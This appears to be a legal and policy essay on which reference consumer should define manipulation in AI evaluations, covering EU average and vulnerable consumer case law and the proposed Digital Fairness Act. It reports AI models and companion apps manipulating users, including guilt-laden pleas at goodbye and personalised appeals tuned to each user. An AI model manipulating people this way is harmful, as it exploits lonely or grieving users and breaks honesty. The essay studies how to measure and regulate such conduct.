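# Which legal standard of the consumer should define manipulation in AI evaluations

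## Why a test for manipulation needs a reference person

Conversational AI is software that talks with people in ordinary language, including general assistants such as ChatGPT, shopping agents that find and buy products, and AI companions, which companies design or market as friends, partners or confidants. All of these systems influence their users. Much of that influence is welcome, since people often turn to a chatbot because they have not yet made up their minds, but some of it is manipulation. Developers now test their models for manipulation, and legislators have started to forbid it. But people differ a great deal in what moves them, so whether a tester or judge finds manipulation depends on whose reaction they consider. Courts have long dealt with this by choosing a reference person, the real or imagined person whose reaction decides whether an influence counts as manipulation.

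### What an evaluation measures

An evaluation is a test of how an AI model behaves. Developers run evaluations before they release a model and publish some of the results in a document called a model card. The simplest evaluations use fixed prompts and score the model's replies. Others use a second model to play the user, or recruit real people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that Google DeepMind ran on its Gemini 3 Pro model. In nine experiments, 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. About two thirds of them discussed it with the model, which was instructed to promote one side. The rest read cards that favoured one side.

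The researchers measured propensity and efficacy separately. Propensity is how often a model uses manipulative techniques. A second language model counted the share of replies that contained at least one of eight techniques, such as an appeal to guilt, an appeal to fear or a false claim of urgency. In the policy conversations, the share was 30.3% when the researchers instructed the model to use such techniques and 8.8% when they only gave it a side to argue. Efficacy is how far a model's influence changes what people believe or do. To measure it, the researchers compared people who had chatted with the model with people who had read cards. They counted how many in each group changed sides or hardened their view, and how many then took an action such as agreeing to sign a petition or giving up part of their bonus.

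Propensity was a poor guide to efficacy. On public policy, Akbulut and colleagues found no significant difference in effect between the model told to manipulate and the model given no such instruction, and appeals to guilt or fear were associated with less belief change. As they point out, their efficacy figures also include honest persuasion, so someone convinced by a sound argument counts the same as someone convinced by a scare.

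A tester can judge propensity from a transcript without knowing who the user was, but efficacy is an effect on particular people and can vary with the group tested. In the same experiments, participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. Some of that difference may have little to do with the model, because the comparison pooled the experimental conditions, and people in one country may simply be more willing to sign petitions or spend a bonus. Even so, it would be rash to quote a single number as the efficacy of Gemini 3 Pro.

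### One goodbye, three people

Suppose a user tells an AI companion that it is time for bed. The companion replies that it will be all alone and pleads to talk a little longer. Below the reply is an offer of a paid plan with unlimited late-night conversation. The paid plan is invented, but the plea is realistic. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found that five popular companion apps gave emotionally manipulative replies to 37.4% of the researchers' goodbyes.

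Three people receive this message. An ordinary adult who downloaded the app last week finds it a bit silly and goes to bed. A woman takes the plan. Her husband died a month ago, and nobody has asked her to stay up and talk since. A man who has confided in the app every day for a year about his health, his marriage and his savings also takes it. He feels no particular pressure, because he is used to doing what the companion suggests.

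Whether the model manipulated the user depends on who the user is, just as whether a dose was too high depends on who took it. The propensity score is identical in all three cases because the words are identical. The outcomes differ, but the two purchases prove little by themselves, since either buyer might have wanted the plan anyway.

Each choice of reference person has a drawback. If the test uses the ordinary adult, the message probably passes, and the company may go on sending it to widows. If it uses the bereaved woman, the message fails, though it would have had little effect on most users, and the company must either drop it for everyone or pry into users' lives to find out who is grieving. If it uses the man who has confided in the app for a year, the same sentence could be acceptable in his first week and unacceptable in his fiftieth, so no one can judge it without the history of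 the conversation.

A tester who uses a mixed crowd still chooses a reference person. Suppose the tester shows the message to 1,000 people and a neutral goodbye to another 1,000, and 2% of each group are recently bereaved. If the message raises purchases by 20 percentage points among the bereaved and has no effect on anyone else, the average rise is 0.4 points, or four extra sales. Chance alone easily produces a gap of that size, so the tester would report no effect. In practice, the tester would have judged the message by its effect on the 980 people who were not grieving.

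### Definitions by technique

Some philosophers would not choose any of the three. On their view, manipulation lies in what the manipulator does, so a good definition names a technique and needs no reference person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most of these definitions into three families: influence that bypasses reason, trickery, and pressure. Covertness is a version of the first. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defend an influential form of it, in which manipulation is hidden influence that the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which proposes an interface for exposing manipulative tactics in chatbots, also describes manipulation as often covert and as bypassing deliberate scrutiny. This approach suits testers because some benchmarks already score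 transcripts for listed techniques, which requires no human participants and counts an attempt even if it fails.

The techniques do not correspond closely to manipulation. The plea in the goodbye example is obvious, not covert, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same difficulty about guilt trips, which the target can hardly fail to notice. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, argues that the tests of hidden influence and of bypassed reason each include some innocent influence and miss some manipulation. A subscription that is tedious to cancel manipulates customers even when they see what is going on. Taking a credible person's word for something bypasses deliberation but is innocent. A tester cannot rely on the wording either, because a sentence like "you promised to give it to me!" may be part of a guilt trip or an ordinary conversation.

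Klenk proposes a better criterion, indifference. An influence is manipulative if it is meant to be effective and its method was not chosen in order to show the person reasons. If the company tuned the plea to keep people on the app, the plea is manipulative towards all three recipients, however they reacted. This is a serious alternative, and it also works for software that has no intentions. But it seems to cover much everyday advertising, and it gives a regulator no way to separate trivial cases from grave ones.

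Definitions meant to avoid a reference person also often end up depending on one. Whether someone could "easily" notice an influence depends on the person. Joel Rudinow's 1978 definition, an early one, covers deception and playing on a supposed weakness of the target. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) finds that notions of manipulation depend on incentives, intent, covertness and harm. At least covertness and harm depend on who is being influenced. Technique is a reasonable guide to what a tester should look for, but it does not determine how much of a technique is too much, or for whom.

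### Three answers from the law

Consumer regulators pay more attention to effects than to intentions. In the Rathenau Instituut's *What does manipulative AI mean for consumers?*, Dries Cuijpers of the Dutch consumer authority said that the effect on consumers matters more in law than intention. He approved of this because a company could otherwise plead that it had no idea what its algorithm was doing. A test based on effects has to specify who is affected, and the law has three candidates from two rather different traditions.

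Consumer law consists of statutes that bind businesses dealing with the public, and an authority can act against a practice without waiting for a particular victim to sue. The main European example is the European Union's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005), or UCPD. Judges developed equity in the English Court of Chancery, which gave relief from bargains that one side had obtained by abusing trust or weakness and that the ordinary courts would have upheld. Courts in England, Australia, the United States and other countries still apply it. An equity case typically concerns one transaction between two parties, one of whom asks the court to undo it. The other may be a business, but may also be a relative, a solicitor or a spiritual adviser.

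The average consumer, the standard figure in European consumer law, is a buyer who is reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect. The reasonable consumer is a close counterpart in American law. The recitals of the UCPD describe a "notional, typical consumer" and add that the test is "not a statistical test", so a judge decides how such a person would typically react and need not commission a survey. The ordinary adult in the goodbye example comes nearest to this figure but is not identical to it, because a court could hold that a circumspect buyer would have been moved by the plea regardless of what that adult did.

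A vulnerable consumer is someone whom the law treats as easier to influence because of their group or circumstances. Under Article 5 of the UCPD, the group must be clearly identifiable and particularly vulnerable because of mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity. Grief does not fit this list well. It would fit better under the Digital Fairness Act (DFA), the regulation that the European Commission proposed on 11 November 2026 to replace the UCPD. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that the proposal adds any specific misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair the consumer's judgement, a phrase the UCPD already uses in its rules on aggressive selling. Parliament and Council have yet to take positions on the proposal, so for now it is uncertain whether the bereaved woman counts as a vulnerable consumer.

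The third standard, the relationship of trust, comes from equity. The reference person is the actual individual who relied on another's guidance, and the court looks closely at what that individual gave or agreed to as a result. If one party's influence displaced the other's free judgement, the court can set the transaction aside for undue influence. A related doctrine, unconscionable conduct, applies when someone knowingly takes advantage of another person's special disadvantage, and it might help the bereaved woman if the company knew of her loss. Undue influence best fits the man who confided in the app for a year, if an app or the company behind it can be in a relationship of trust at all.

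The term "undue influence" causes confusion because it has different meanings in the UCPD and in equity. The UCPD defines it as exploiting a position of power to apply pressure in a way that significantly limits the consumer's ability to make an informed decision. A court applying equity can intervene even if there was only trust and no pressure. The man who did what his companion suggested may therefore have an argument in equity that he would not have under the UCPD.

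### The parts of a legal standard

A working legal standard has five parts, and the reference person is only one of them, so two standards that share a reference person can still lead to opposite results.

- The reference person. Under Article 5 of the UCPD this is the average consumer whom a practice reaches or to whom the trader addresses it, or the average member of a group if the trader directs the practice at one. In equity it is the individual before the court.
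- The kind of influence forbidden. The general rule in the UCPD covers conduct that falls short of professional diligence, meaning the skill and care that consumers may reasonably expect from an honest trader. Legislators may also ban listed practices outright.
- The size of effect required. The UCPD asks for material distortion: the practice must appreciably impair the consumer's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead to a transactional decision that the consumer would not otherwise have taken. Buying the paid plan is such a decision. Under the general rule a likely distortion is enough, so an authority need not find a customer who gave in.
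- Who must prove it. The UCPD leaves the burden of proof to national law, while encouraging courts and authorities to make traders produce evidence for their factual claims. In equity, a claimant who shows a relationship of trust and a transaction that calls for explanation can leave the stronger party to justify it.
- What follows from a breach. Member states must provide penalties that are "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". The usual remedy in equity is narrower and more personal: the court undoes the transaction.

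These parts compensate for one another. A legislator who chooses a fairly robust reference person can still protect weaker people by requiring only a small effect, or by making the company prove that its message was harmless. Developers set some of these parts when they build an evaluation, whether or not they intend to. The techniques they score define the forbidden influence, the pass mark sets the size of effect, and the participants serve as the reference person. Akbulut and colleagues recruited participants through crowd-working platforms, so their efficacy figures describe how crowd workers react. The burden of proof and the consequences of failure have to come from a company's release policy or a statute, because a test result includes neither.

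## The average consumer

Several EU laws use the term "average consumer", but Schebesta and Purnhagen found in *Island or Ocean* that only the UCPD has produced significant case law about it. The standard matters most in Article 5(2), the UCPD's general ban on unfair commercial practices.

### The test in Article 5(2)

A commercial practice is unfair under Article 5(2) if it falls short of professional diligence and materially distorts, or is likely to materially distort, the economic behaviour of the average consumer. An authority has to establish both conditions.

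The UCPD defines "commercial practice" broadly, as any act, omission or course of conduct by a trader that is directly connected with promoting, selling or supplying a product. In the goodbye example, the companion's plea to stay and talk easily qualifies because an offer of a paid plan appears right below it. The UCPD probably does not cover a chatbot that talks someone into supporting a tax reform, unless the conversation helps to sell something. Akbulut and colleagues nevertheless measured this kind of influence in their public policy experiments.

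The UCPD measures professional diligence by honest market practice or good faith in the trader's field. Even if most companion apps plead with users who want to leave, a court can still find the practice dishonest. Companion apps are also too new to have much settled practice for comparison. Under recital 20, mandatory rules specific to a sector are evidence of what diligence requires, so the diligence condition should become easier to apply to chatbots as legislators adopt rules for them.

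Material distortion requires both an impaired choice and a changed decision, so a large effect on sales is not enough. A half-price offer might double the number of people who take the companion's paid plan, but it would not be a material distortion, because customers can weigh a price for themselves. Recital 6 expressly allows incentives of this kind. A fake countdown clock would be unlawful, but if it also doubled sales, an efficacy test that only counts purchases would give it the same score as the discount.

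The decision must be transactional. This includes decisions to buy, pay for, keep or dispose of a product, or to exercise a contractual right such as cancellation, as well as decisions not to do these things. The EU's Court of Justice extended the term in *Trento Sviluppo* (2013) to closely connected decisions, such as entering a shop. The European Commission's 2021 guidance on the UCPD, which does not bind courts, also includes decisions to keep using a service. Staying up another half hour to use the companion's free version is a transactional decision only if a court accepts the Commission's reading.

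The remaining element is the reference person, normally the average consumer. If the trader directs the practice at a particular group, the reference person is the average member of that group, such as the average child for an advert aimed at children. Article 5(3) separately protects vulnerable groups that the trader did not target but could have foreseen affecting.

### From egg boxes to bank loans

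The average consumer began as a tool of trade policy. Hinrichs and De Hert (2025), in *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca*, trace the figure to *Cassis de Dijon* (1979), in which the Court of Justice preferred informing consumers to prohibiting products. National governments were keeping out foreign goods on the ground that local shoppers might misunderstand them, and assuming a more gullible shopper made a ban easier to justify. *Mars* (1995) concerned ice cream bars with a "+10%" marking that covered more than a tenth of the wrapper. The Court said that reasonably circumspect consumers know that the size of such a marking need not match the size of the increase.

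The full formula comes from the Court of Justice's *Gut Springenheide* (1998). A German company sold eggs in packs labelled "six-grain". The six cereals made up only 60% of the hens' feed, and the company put a slip in each pack praising the feed's effect on the eggs. The local food office ordered the company to remove the label and the slip, and fined its director. Two German courts sided with the office. The second found that a significant proportion of buyers would wrongly think that the hens ate only the six cereals. The company objected that the court had no expert evidence of this.

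Germany's Federal Administrative Court then asked the Court of Justice whether it should find out what real buyers expected, by a survey if necessary, or apply an objective idea of a buyer that only lawyers can interpret. If real expectations counted, it also asked whether the test was the informed average consumer or the casual one. The Court answered that in earlier cases it had considered what an average consumer who is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect" would presumably expect. It had done so without polls or experts, and national courts should generally do the same. It left the German judges to decide the dispute over the eggs.

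Later cases showed that the standard was flexible. In *Case C-220/98*, the Court of Justice considered whether buyers of a firming cream with "lifting" in its name would expect results like those of a facelift. The Court applied the average consumer standard but told the German court to check whether social, cultural or linguistic factors gave the word a special meaning for German buyers. The UCPD later adopted that qualification. In *Teekanne* (2015), a box of fruit tea carried pictures of raspberries and vanilla flowers, but the tea contained neither. The list of ingredients was accurate, which had been enough in earlier cases, but the Court held that the packaging could still mislead. *The Behaviour of the Average Consumer* (2016) describes the judgment as a significant realignment towards how people actually shop.

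### Compass Banca and cognitive bias

In 2022 an Italian court asked whether the concept of the average consumer was out of date. The case concerned the lender Compass Banca, which between January 2015 and July 2018 offered its customers personal loans together with insurance against risks not necessarily linked to the loan, such as a decline in health. Customers could get the loan without the insurance, but the bank presented the two together and customers signed both contracts at the same sitting, so many may have believed that the insurance was required. Psychologists call this a framing effect, meaning that people choose differently depending on how the options are presented.

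The Italian competition authority wanted a seven-day gap between the two signatures. Compass Banca called this disproportionate and offered instead to phone customers a week after they signed, ask whether they still wanted the insurance, and cover the premium for those seven days. The authority rejected the offer, and in November 2019 it found the practice aggressive and fined the bank €4.7 million. On appeal, Italy's Council of State asked the Court of Justice whether the average consumer should reflect research on bounded rationality as well as *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational actor of economic theory. That research shows that people make decisions with limited attention, memory and information.

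On 14 November 2024, the CJEU kept the definition in *Compass Banca SpA contre Autorità Garante della Concorrenza e del Mercato* (2024) and explained each half of it. A reasonably well-informed consumer knows what any consumer can be presumed to know, but not the details of the particular deal, which the trader must supply. Defining the consumer as reasonably observant and circumspect does not exclude the possibility that, in the ruling's words, "an individual's decision-making capacity may be impaired by constraints, such as cognitive biases".

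The CJEU held that a practice that risks triggering a bias is unfair only if it is "duly established" that, in the specific situation, the practice would affect a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person strongly enough to distort that person's behaviour materially. A bias therefore counts only if the average consumer shares it. Framing effects are common enough to qualify, but a susceptibility found mainly among lonely people would not, at least under this part of the test.

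The CJEU held that presenting two offers together is not in itself undue influence under the UCPD, because it involves no pressure, even if it is likely to produce a framing bias. The practice could still be misleading, which the Italian court would have to decide. If the practice was unfair, the authority could impose a cooling-off period, provided no equally effective measure would restrict the bank less.

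Emiliou (2024), in *Opinion of Advocate General Emiliou delivered on 25 April 2024*, had advised the Court to go somewhat further. An advocate general gives the judges an independent, non-binding opinion. Emiliou argued that "reasonably" does not mean "perfectly" or even "particularly", and that the formula only excludes people so careless that protecting them would be disproportionate. He also thought that the UCPD protects the ability to make an informed decision, whether or not the consumer would have used it well. He added that the average consumer might be unable to act rationally at all in some situations, such as when faced with a product that people tend to buy compulsively or under emotional stress. The Court agreed that judges should take realistic considerations into account, but it did not repeat the example. The example would have helped anyone assessing AI companions, because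 a product that people turn to late at night when they feel low fits the description fairly well.

Commentators disagree about how much the judgment changed. Poznański, in *The bounded rationality of the average consumer*, reads it as allowing a new approach to the average consumer's characteristics. Hinrichs and De Hert call it a very cautious adaptation and think the threshold for proving an unfair practice from bias alone is rather high. The second reading seems closer to the text. The Court said judges may consider biases but gave them no presumption to apply, so an authority that relies on a bias must prove its effect in each case.

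### What "not a statistical test" means

Recital 18 of the UCPD states that the average consumer test is not a statistical one, so "average" does not mean a mean or a median. Even if surveys showed that seven in ten people never read the price terms of an app, the average consumer might still read them, because the standard combines what people typically do with what the law may fairly expect of them. *Who is the average consumer?* (2024), a commentary on Compass Banca, argues that national judges using their own faculty of judgement, as the recital requires, must decide how much protection consumers should have, which is a normative question that behavioural research cannot answer.

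Surveys are still admissible. A court that finds a case particularly difficult may order a survey or an expert report under its national law, which also determines what percentage of misled consumers is enough. The Court of Justice described such evidence as guidance for the court's judgment, so the judge may disagree with it.

This is awkward for evaluation designers because they cannot recruit the average consumer. Suppose a tester shows the companion's plea to 1,000 randomly chosen adults and finds that it raises purchases of the paid plan by 12 percentage points. The result would show how the plea affected those adults, but not whether a reasonably circumspect person would have given in. Perhaps the extra buyers were careless. Or perhaps they were sensible people who were tired and fond of the companion, and a judge would say that anyone might have done the same.

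Without data, a judge has only intuition, and intuitions about chatbots are probably worse than intuitions about eggs, which every judge has bought. Many judges have never spent an evening with an AI companion and might assume that no sensible adult could feel sorry for one. Compass Banca partly corrects this, since "duly established" must mean more than a judge's hunch. The most workable approach is for experiments to show how strongly people react and for judges to decide how much resistance the law may demand of them.

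### The American and British versions

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) set out a test in its October 1983 policy statement on deception. A claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances, and if it is material, meaning likely to affect what they do or decide about a product. Before that, American courts had often held that the law also protected the ignorant, the unthinking and the credulous. The FTC did not want to act on every odd misunderstanding, and its stock example is the belief that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark.

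The FTC's reasonable consumer resembles Europe's average consumer but is somewhat easier to deceive. Under the FTC's 1983 statement, an advert can have more than one reasonable meaning, and the seller is liable if any of them is false. Misleading a significant minority of reasonable consumers is enough, even if most people take the advert another way. As in Europe, the standard changes when a seller targets a particular group, and the FTC then considers how an ordinary member of that group would react. Its example is the terminally ill, who may be especially receptive to exaggerated claims of a cure.

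The American test is also narrower in that it covers only deception. A seller who presses people hard without misleading them falls under the FTC's separate power over unfair practices, which covers substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that no benefit to consumers or competition outweighs. The companion's plea, "I will be all alone", is arguably false, but a reasonable consumer knows that software does not get lonely and may feel guilty anyway. The FTC would have trouble calling that deception. To call it unfair, the agency would have to show substantial injury, which is hard if the plan costs a few dollars a month, although small losses to very many people can add up.

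The United Kingdom implemented the UCPD in regulations of 2008. As Lewis Silkin's *European court considers cognitive bias when applying average consumer test* (2024) explains, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 replaces those regulations with equivalent provisions. The new provisions, which have applied since April 2025, keep both the reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect consumer and the switch to the average member of a targeted group. Since Brexit, British courts may take new judgments of the EU's court into account but need not follow them, so a judge in London could adopt the reasoning on cognitive bias in Compass Banca or decline to. The same companion app could therefore be judged differently in Dublin and Belfast, even though the wording of the law is nearly identical.

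### The case for the standard

The main attraction of the average consumer standard is that a company can apply it before sending a message. The company can ask whether the message would cloud a careful customer's judgement without knowing which recipients are grieving or short of money. Legal certainty was among the UCPD's stated aims, and recital 12 refers to a single framework for businesses and consumers across the EU. Under Article 11, courts and authorities can also stop a practice before it begins, without proof of actual damage or bad intent. Developers who evaluate a model before release are in much the same position, since they too must judge a practice before it has harmed anyone.

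A standard based on a robust consumer also permits ordinary persuasion. Sellers routinely flatter, exaggerate and appeal to feelings, and most of this is harmless. If the standard were based on the most suggestible user, a companion chatbot could hardly tell anyone it had enjoyed the conversation, because someone might keep talking out of politeness. A general assistant might have to avoid recommending anything.

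Another argument for the average-consumer standard is that it respects adults. *Consumer information in the case law of the European Court of Justice*, written from a German point of view, criticizes German courts for having portrayed consumers as helpless, immature and in need of protection from advertising. It favors the Court of Justice's sensible, attentive buyer, who can see through a sales message, and calls for a balance between market freedom and protection. This argument has some merit. Many people use AI companions knowingly and enjoy them, and a law that treated their affection as a symptom would be insulting as well as restrictive.

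However, the claim about predictability is weaker than it looks. *The Legal Uncertainty of the Regulatory Regime Governing Online Choice Architecture* (Jakubek, 2026) lists the average consumer standard among the sources of legal uncertainty about how companies may design online choices. Because Compass Banca left national courts so much discretion, Hinrichs and De Hert expect them to diverge on when bias has materially distorted a decision. The same standard could therefore produce different results across the EU's 27 legal systems.

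### The case against

The oldest complaint, made by critics of the UCPD since at least 2007, is that hardly anyone is as careful as the formula suggests. Behavioural research has mostly supported them. Compass Banca only partly answers this complaint. The average consumer is no longer *homo economicus*, if the Court ever saw them that way, but is still someone who pays reasonable attention. *Who is the average consumer?* adds that the behavioural critique is too narrow, because other people, social habits and institutions shape choices as much as individual biases do. This matters for AI companions because their appeal is largely social.

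A more serious problem for conversational AI is that this body of law developed around false or missing information, and its typical remedy is disclosure. In one case about a computer with pre-installed software, the Court of Justice suggested that a trader can satisfy the fairness requirement particularly by giving correct information, though Emiliou warns against reading too much into this. Disclosure was not enough even for the tea buyers, who had an accurate list of ingredients. It helps even less for the person trying to say goodnight to a companion, who already knows that the companion is software, what the plan costs and how to cancel it. More facts would not weaken the companion's plea, because it works by making the person feel guilty, and people can feel guilty towards something they know has no feelings.

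The UCPD addresses some emotional pressure through its rules on aggressive practices and its annex of practices that are always unfair, whoever receives them. Item 30 of the annex forbids a trader to tell a consumer explicitly that the trader's job or livelihood will be in jeopardy unless the consumer buys. An AI companion that says it will be lonely comes close to this, but it is not talking about its livelihood, and courts cannot extend the list by analogy because it is exhaustive. A court must therefore judge the plea under the ordinary test, where the company can argue that a circumspect adult would have ignored it.

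### When every user gets a different message

Critics of the average consumer standard object that a chatbot sends no common message for an average person to receive. Everyone who bought the six-grain eggs saw the same box, but a chatbot writes a new reply for each user, based on what that user has just said and perhaps on months of earlier conversation. If a companion chatbot tells a widow that her husband would have wanted her to have someone to talk to, it makes little sense to ask how a typical adult would take that sentence, because a typical adult would never have received it.

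Personalisation also biases the measurement, which strengthens the objection. Suppose a chatbot has ten different appeals, each of which sways one user in ten, and every user is susceptible to exactly one. Over a few weeks, the chatbot learns which appeal works on whom. If a tester then shows one of its messages to a random group, nine in ten people will be unmoved, and the tester will conclude that the average person is safe, even though the chatbot is swaying all of its users. No real system matches people so well, but whenever a system picks messages because they suit the recipient, a test on other people will understate its effect.

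Part of this problem disappears if the court looks at the whole system instead of a single message. The UCPD's definition of a commercial practice includes a "course of conduct", and that wording does not prevent a court from treating the company's method of choosing appeals as the practice. That method reaches every user, so the court can ask how a reasonably circumspect person would fare against software that has learned what persuades them. In the invented example, that person would fare badly. To produce evidence for such a case, a tester would have to let the system adapt to each participant, since saved transcripts would miss the effect.

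The usual legal reply relies on the second half of Article 5(2), which makes the average member of a group the standard when a trader directs a practice at that group. If a company shows its late-night plan only to people who often chat after midnight, a judge can ask how an ordinary night-time user would react. If it buys a list of recently bereaved people to target, the judge considers an ordinary bereaved person, and the widow in the goodbye example has a much stronger case. This reply works well for conventional targeted advertising.

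Judging a practice by its effect on the average member of the group it is directed at works less well for conversation. The test requires someone to have directed the practice at that group, but a chatbot may detect grief in a remark and adjust its tone although nobody at the company decided to target the grieving. A court could attribute the chatbot's behavior to the company, but the word "directed" does not clearly require it. A model trained on millions of conversations can also respond differently to people who share a pattern of phrasing and timing that no human has noticed, and it is hard to picture the average member of a group that nobody can describe.

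Groups can also shrink to one person. The Commission's 2021 guidance accepts this and suggests that for highly personalised practices the benchmark can be the single person who was subject to the personalisation. This is sensible as protection, but the average member of a group of one is that person, with all their habits and weaknesses. The standard then loses its advantages, and the company can no longer apply it in advance by imagining one careful customer.

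The man who confided in his companion every day for a year shows a further limit. He belonged to no particular group when he signed up. He is easy to influence now because of his history with this one companion, including what he has told it and how often its advice turned out well. A court could define the group as people who have been users for more than a year and consider their average member, but this would capture only part of the effect, because his trust in the companion is not a characteristic he shares with other customers.

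### Whether to redefine the figure

These difficulties have led to a political dispute over whether the law should redefine the average consumer. BEUC, the umbrella organisation of European consumer groups, supports a new definition, while DIGITALEUROPE, which represents digital technology companies, opposes one. Legislators could settle the matter in the DFA.

The intellectual case for a change owes much to Natali Helberger and colleagues, who argued in a 2021 study published by BEUC that vulnerability is the normal condition online. They argued that even a careful and educated person is at a structural disadvantage, because companies observe their customers continuously, control the environment in which they choose and can experiment on them. Hinrichs and De Hert report that some scholars similarly think digital choice environments infer, amplify or even create vulnerabilities, and that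 the UCPD's benchmark is ill-equipped to deal with this. They also note that the Court could have treated vulnerability as universal in Compass Banca but did not.

Companies can reasonably answer that the existing average consumer standard is flexible, and Compass Banca confirmed that courts can take biases into account without new legislation. A new definition would discard much of the case law built up since the 1990s, and businesses would wait years to learn what it meant. It would also apply to everything consumers buy, including products whose marketing chatbots have not made more manipulative. It is not obvious why egg producers, for example, should have to write their packaging for readers who are more easily misled.

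BEUC is right about the problem, but a new definition may be the wrong remedy. If everyone is vulnerable, the term no longer distinguishes between a widow, a bored teenager and a contract lawyer, and courts would need another way to permit harmless persuasion. The companies' answer does not address who holds the evidence. Compass Banca requires proof that a practice distorts decisions in the specific situation. For a chatbot that adapts to each user, the company holds the conversation logs and the results of any experiments, so an authority could choose the right reference consumer and still be unable to prove its case. Changing who has to produce that evidence would probably help users more than changing how recital 18 describes the average consumer, and it would leave the rules for sellers of ordinary goods, such as eggs, unchanged.

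## The vulnerable consumer

If a companion app sends the same plea to every user who says goodnight, the company has not directed it at anyone in particular, and the average consumer is still the reference person. The bereaved woman in the goodbye example then has to rely on Article 5(3) of the UCPD. It applies when a practice is likely to materially distort the behaviour only of a clearly identifiable group whose members are particularly vulnerable to the practice or the product because of mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity, and the trader could reasonably have foreseen this. The court then considers how the average member of that group would react.

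Article 5(3) changes which consumer a court considers but leaves the rest of the general rule in place. An authority that persuades a court to assess the plea by its effect on bereaved people must still show that the company fell short of professional diligence and that the plea was likely to distort those people's decisions. Traders also remain free to exaggerate in ways that nobody would take literally.

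### The elements of Article 5(3)

The Court of Justice held in *UPC Magyarország* (2015) that a company can commit an unfair practice by giving wrong information to a single customer. But an authority that relies on vulnerability must still place that customer in a group, and the choice of group can decide the case. Most adults who lost a relative in the past five years are coping, so the average member of that group may resist the companion's plea. Women widowed in the past month are probably easier to sway, but a company is less likely to have had them in mind.

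Article 5(3) of the UCPD lists three causes of vulnerability: infirmity, which covers illness and disability; age, which covers both the young and the old; and credulity, a readiness to believe what one hears. Credulity is the loosest of the three, and the Commission's 2021 guidance stretches it to anyone who is, for whatever reason, particularly open to a practice. The guidance also treats vulnerability as something that can come and go with the situation. On that reading, the bereaved woman qualifies. Recital 19 gives the Commission some support because it introduces the same causes with "such as", which suggests that the list is not exhaustive, but Article 5(3) contains no such words. Credulity is also an odd description of her, because she believes nothing false about the companion and only wants the conversation not to end.

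The foresight condition protects traders from liability for effects that no sensible company would have predicted. It depends on what a company should have anticipated, regardless of what its staff knew. Under the Commission's guidance, traders need only take reasonable steps to look for such effects and reduce them. A company that advertises its AI companion as someone who is always there for you should expect lonely people to sign up. The maker of a general assistant has less reason to expect them, at least until it can see from its own usage data how many people turn to the assistant for comfort.

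### Three German cases

The Court of Justice has said little about Article 5(3), so national courts have had to work out its limits. In 2013 the Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's highest civil court, considered a television advert in which the confectioner Haribo invited viewers to buy five packs of sweets and enter a prize draw. The lower courts had banned the campaign, partly because it appealed to children. The Bundesgerichtshof allowed it, holding that a court should take the perspective of a vulnerable group only if the practice will foreseeably influence that group alone, so it was not enough that the advert might influence children too.

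This creates a problem for applying Article 5(3) to chatbots. Suppose the companion's plea raises purchases of the paid plan by 20 percentage points among the recently bereaved, by 15 among people with depression and by 2 among everyone else. On the strictest reading, the plea does not influence any one group alone, so the test still uses the average consumer, and a rise of 2 points may well be too small to matter. A company would then face less legal risk from a plea that works on two vulnerable groups than from one that works on a single group.

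"Only" makes more sense if it just means that the average consumer would resist the practice, since Article 5(2) already covers practices that sway the average consumer. A court could then consider each vulnerable group separately. The Haribo judgment points towards the stricter reading, though it did not concern a practice affecting several vulnerable groups.

Cases about children have succeeded under other rules. Also in 2013, the Bundesgerichtshof objected to an advert for the online game *Runes of Magic* that invited players to give their armour and weapons that certain something. The court relied on item 28 of the UCPD's annex, which bans adverts that directly urge children to buy, so nobody had to prove that the advert distorted a decision. The annex also bans false claims that a product can cure an illness. These bans cover some of the most familiar ways of exploiting young or sick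 people, which may partly explain why Article 5(3) has so little case law.

Even when children are the reference group, courts expect a fair amount of judgment from them. In 2014 the Bundesgerichtshof considered an electronics shop's offer of two euros off a purchase for every top grade on a pupil's school report. The court accepted that the offer addressed schoolchildren but found that it neither put improper pressure on them nor exploited their inexperience. The ruling seems to imply that an ordinary schoolchild can cope with a discount. By the same logic, an ordinary widow can cope with a subscription offer, so her case depends on what the plea adds to the offer.

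### The proposed new wording

The DFA, which Parliament and Council still have to negotiate, would rewrite Article 5(3). As a regulation, it would apply directly, replacing the 27 sets of national rules that implement the UCPD. The explanatory memorandum in the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) states that the proposal carries over the UCPD's substance, including the general clause, "while maintaining the level of consumer protection".

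*Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026) gives experts' first reactions to the draft. Christoph Busch, a professor of European business law, calls it the largest reform of consumer law in 20 years. The draft would apply 12 months after entering into force, and the published timetable has it fully binding by 2030 at the latest, so the UCPD will continue to govern companion apps for some time.

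The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog compares the old and new causes of vulnerability. The draft replaces "mental or physical infirmity" with "disability", keeps age and credulity, and adds "any specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". The added words come from Article 9(c) of the UCPD, on aggressive selling, which also requires the trader to be aware of the misfortune. Article 5(3) requires only that the trader could have foreseen the effect. If legislators combine the new causes with Article 5(3)'s condition, a company could be responsible for exploiting grief it had not noticed but should have anticipated.

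Early readers disagree about whether the new wording helps consumers. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome it as recognition that vulnerability can result from personal circumstances and does not depend on categories such as age or disability. They say the draft writes into the law itself several interpretations of the UCPD that have emerged over the years, including this one and the rule that continuing to use a service is a transactional decision.

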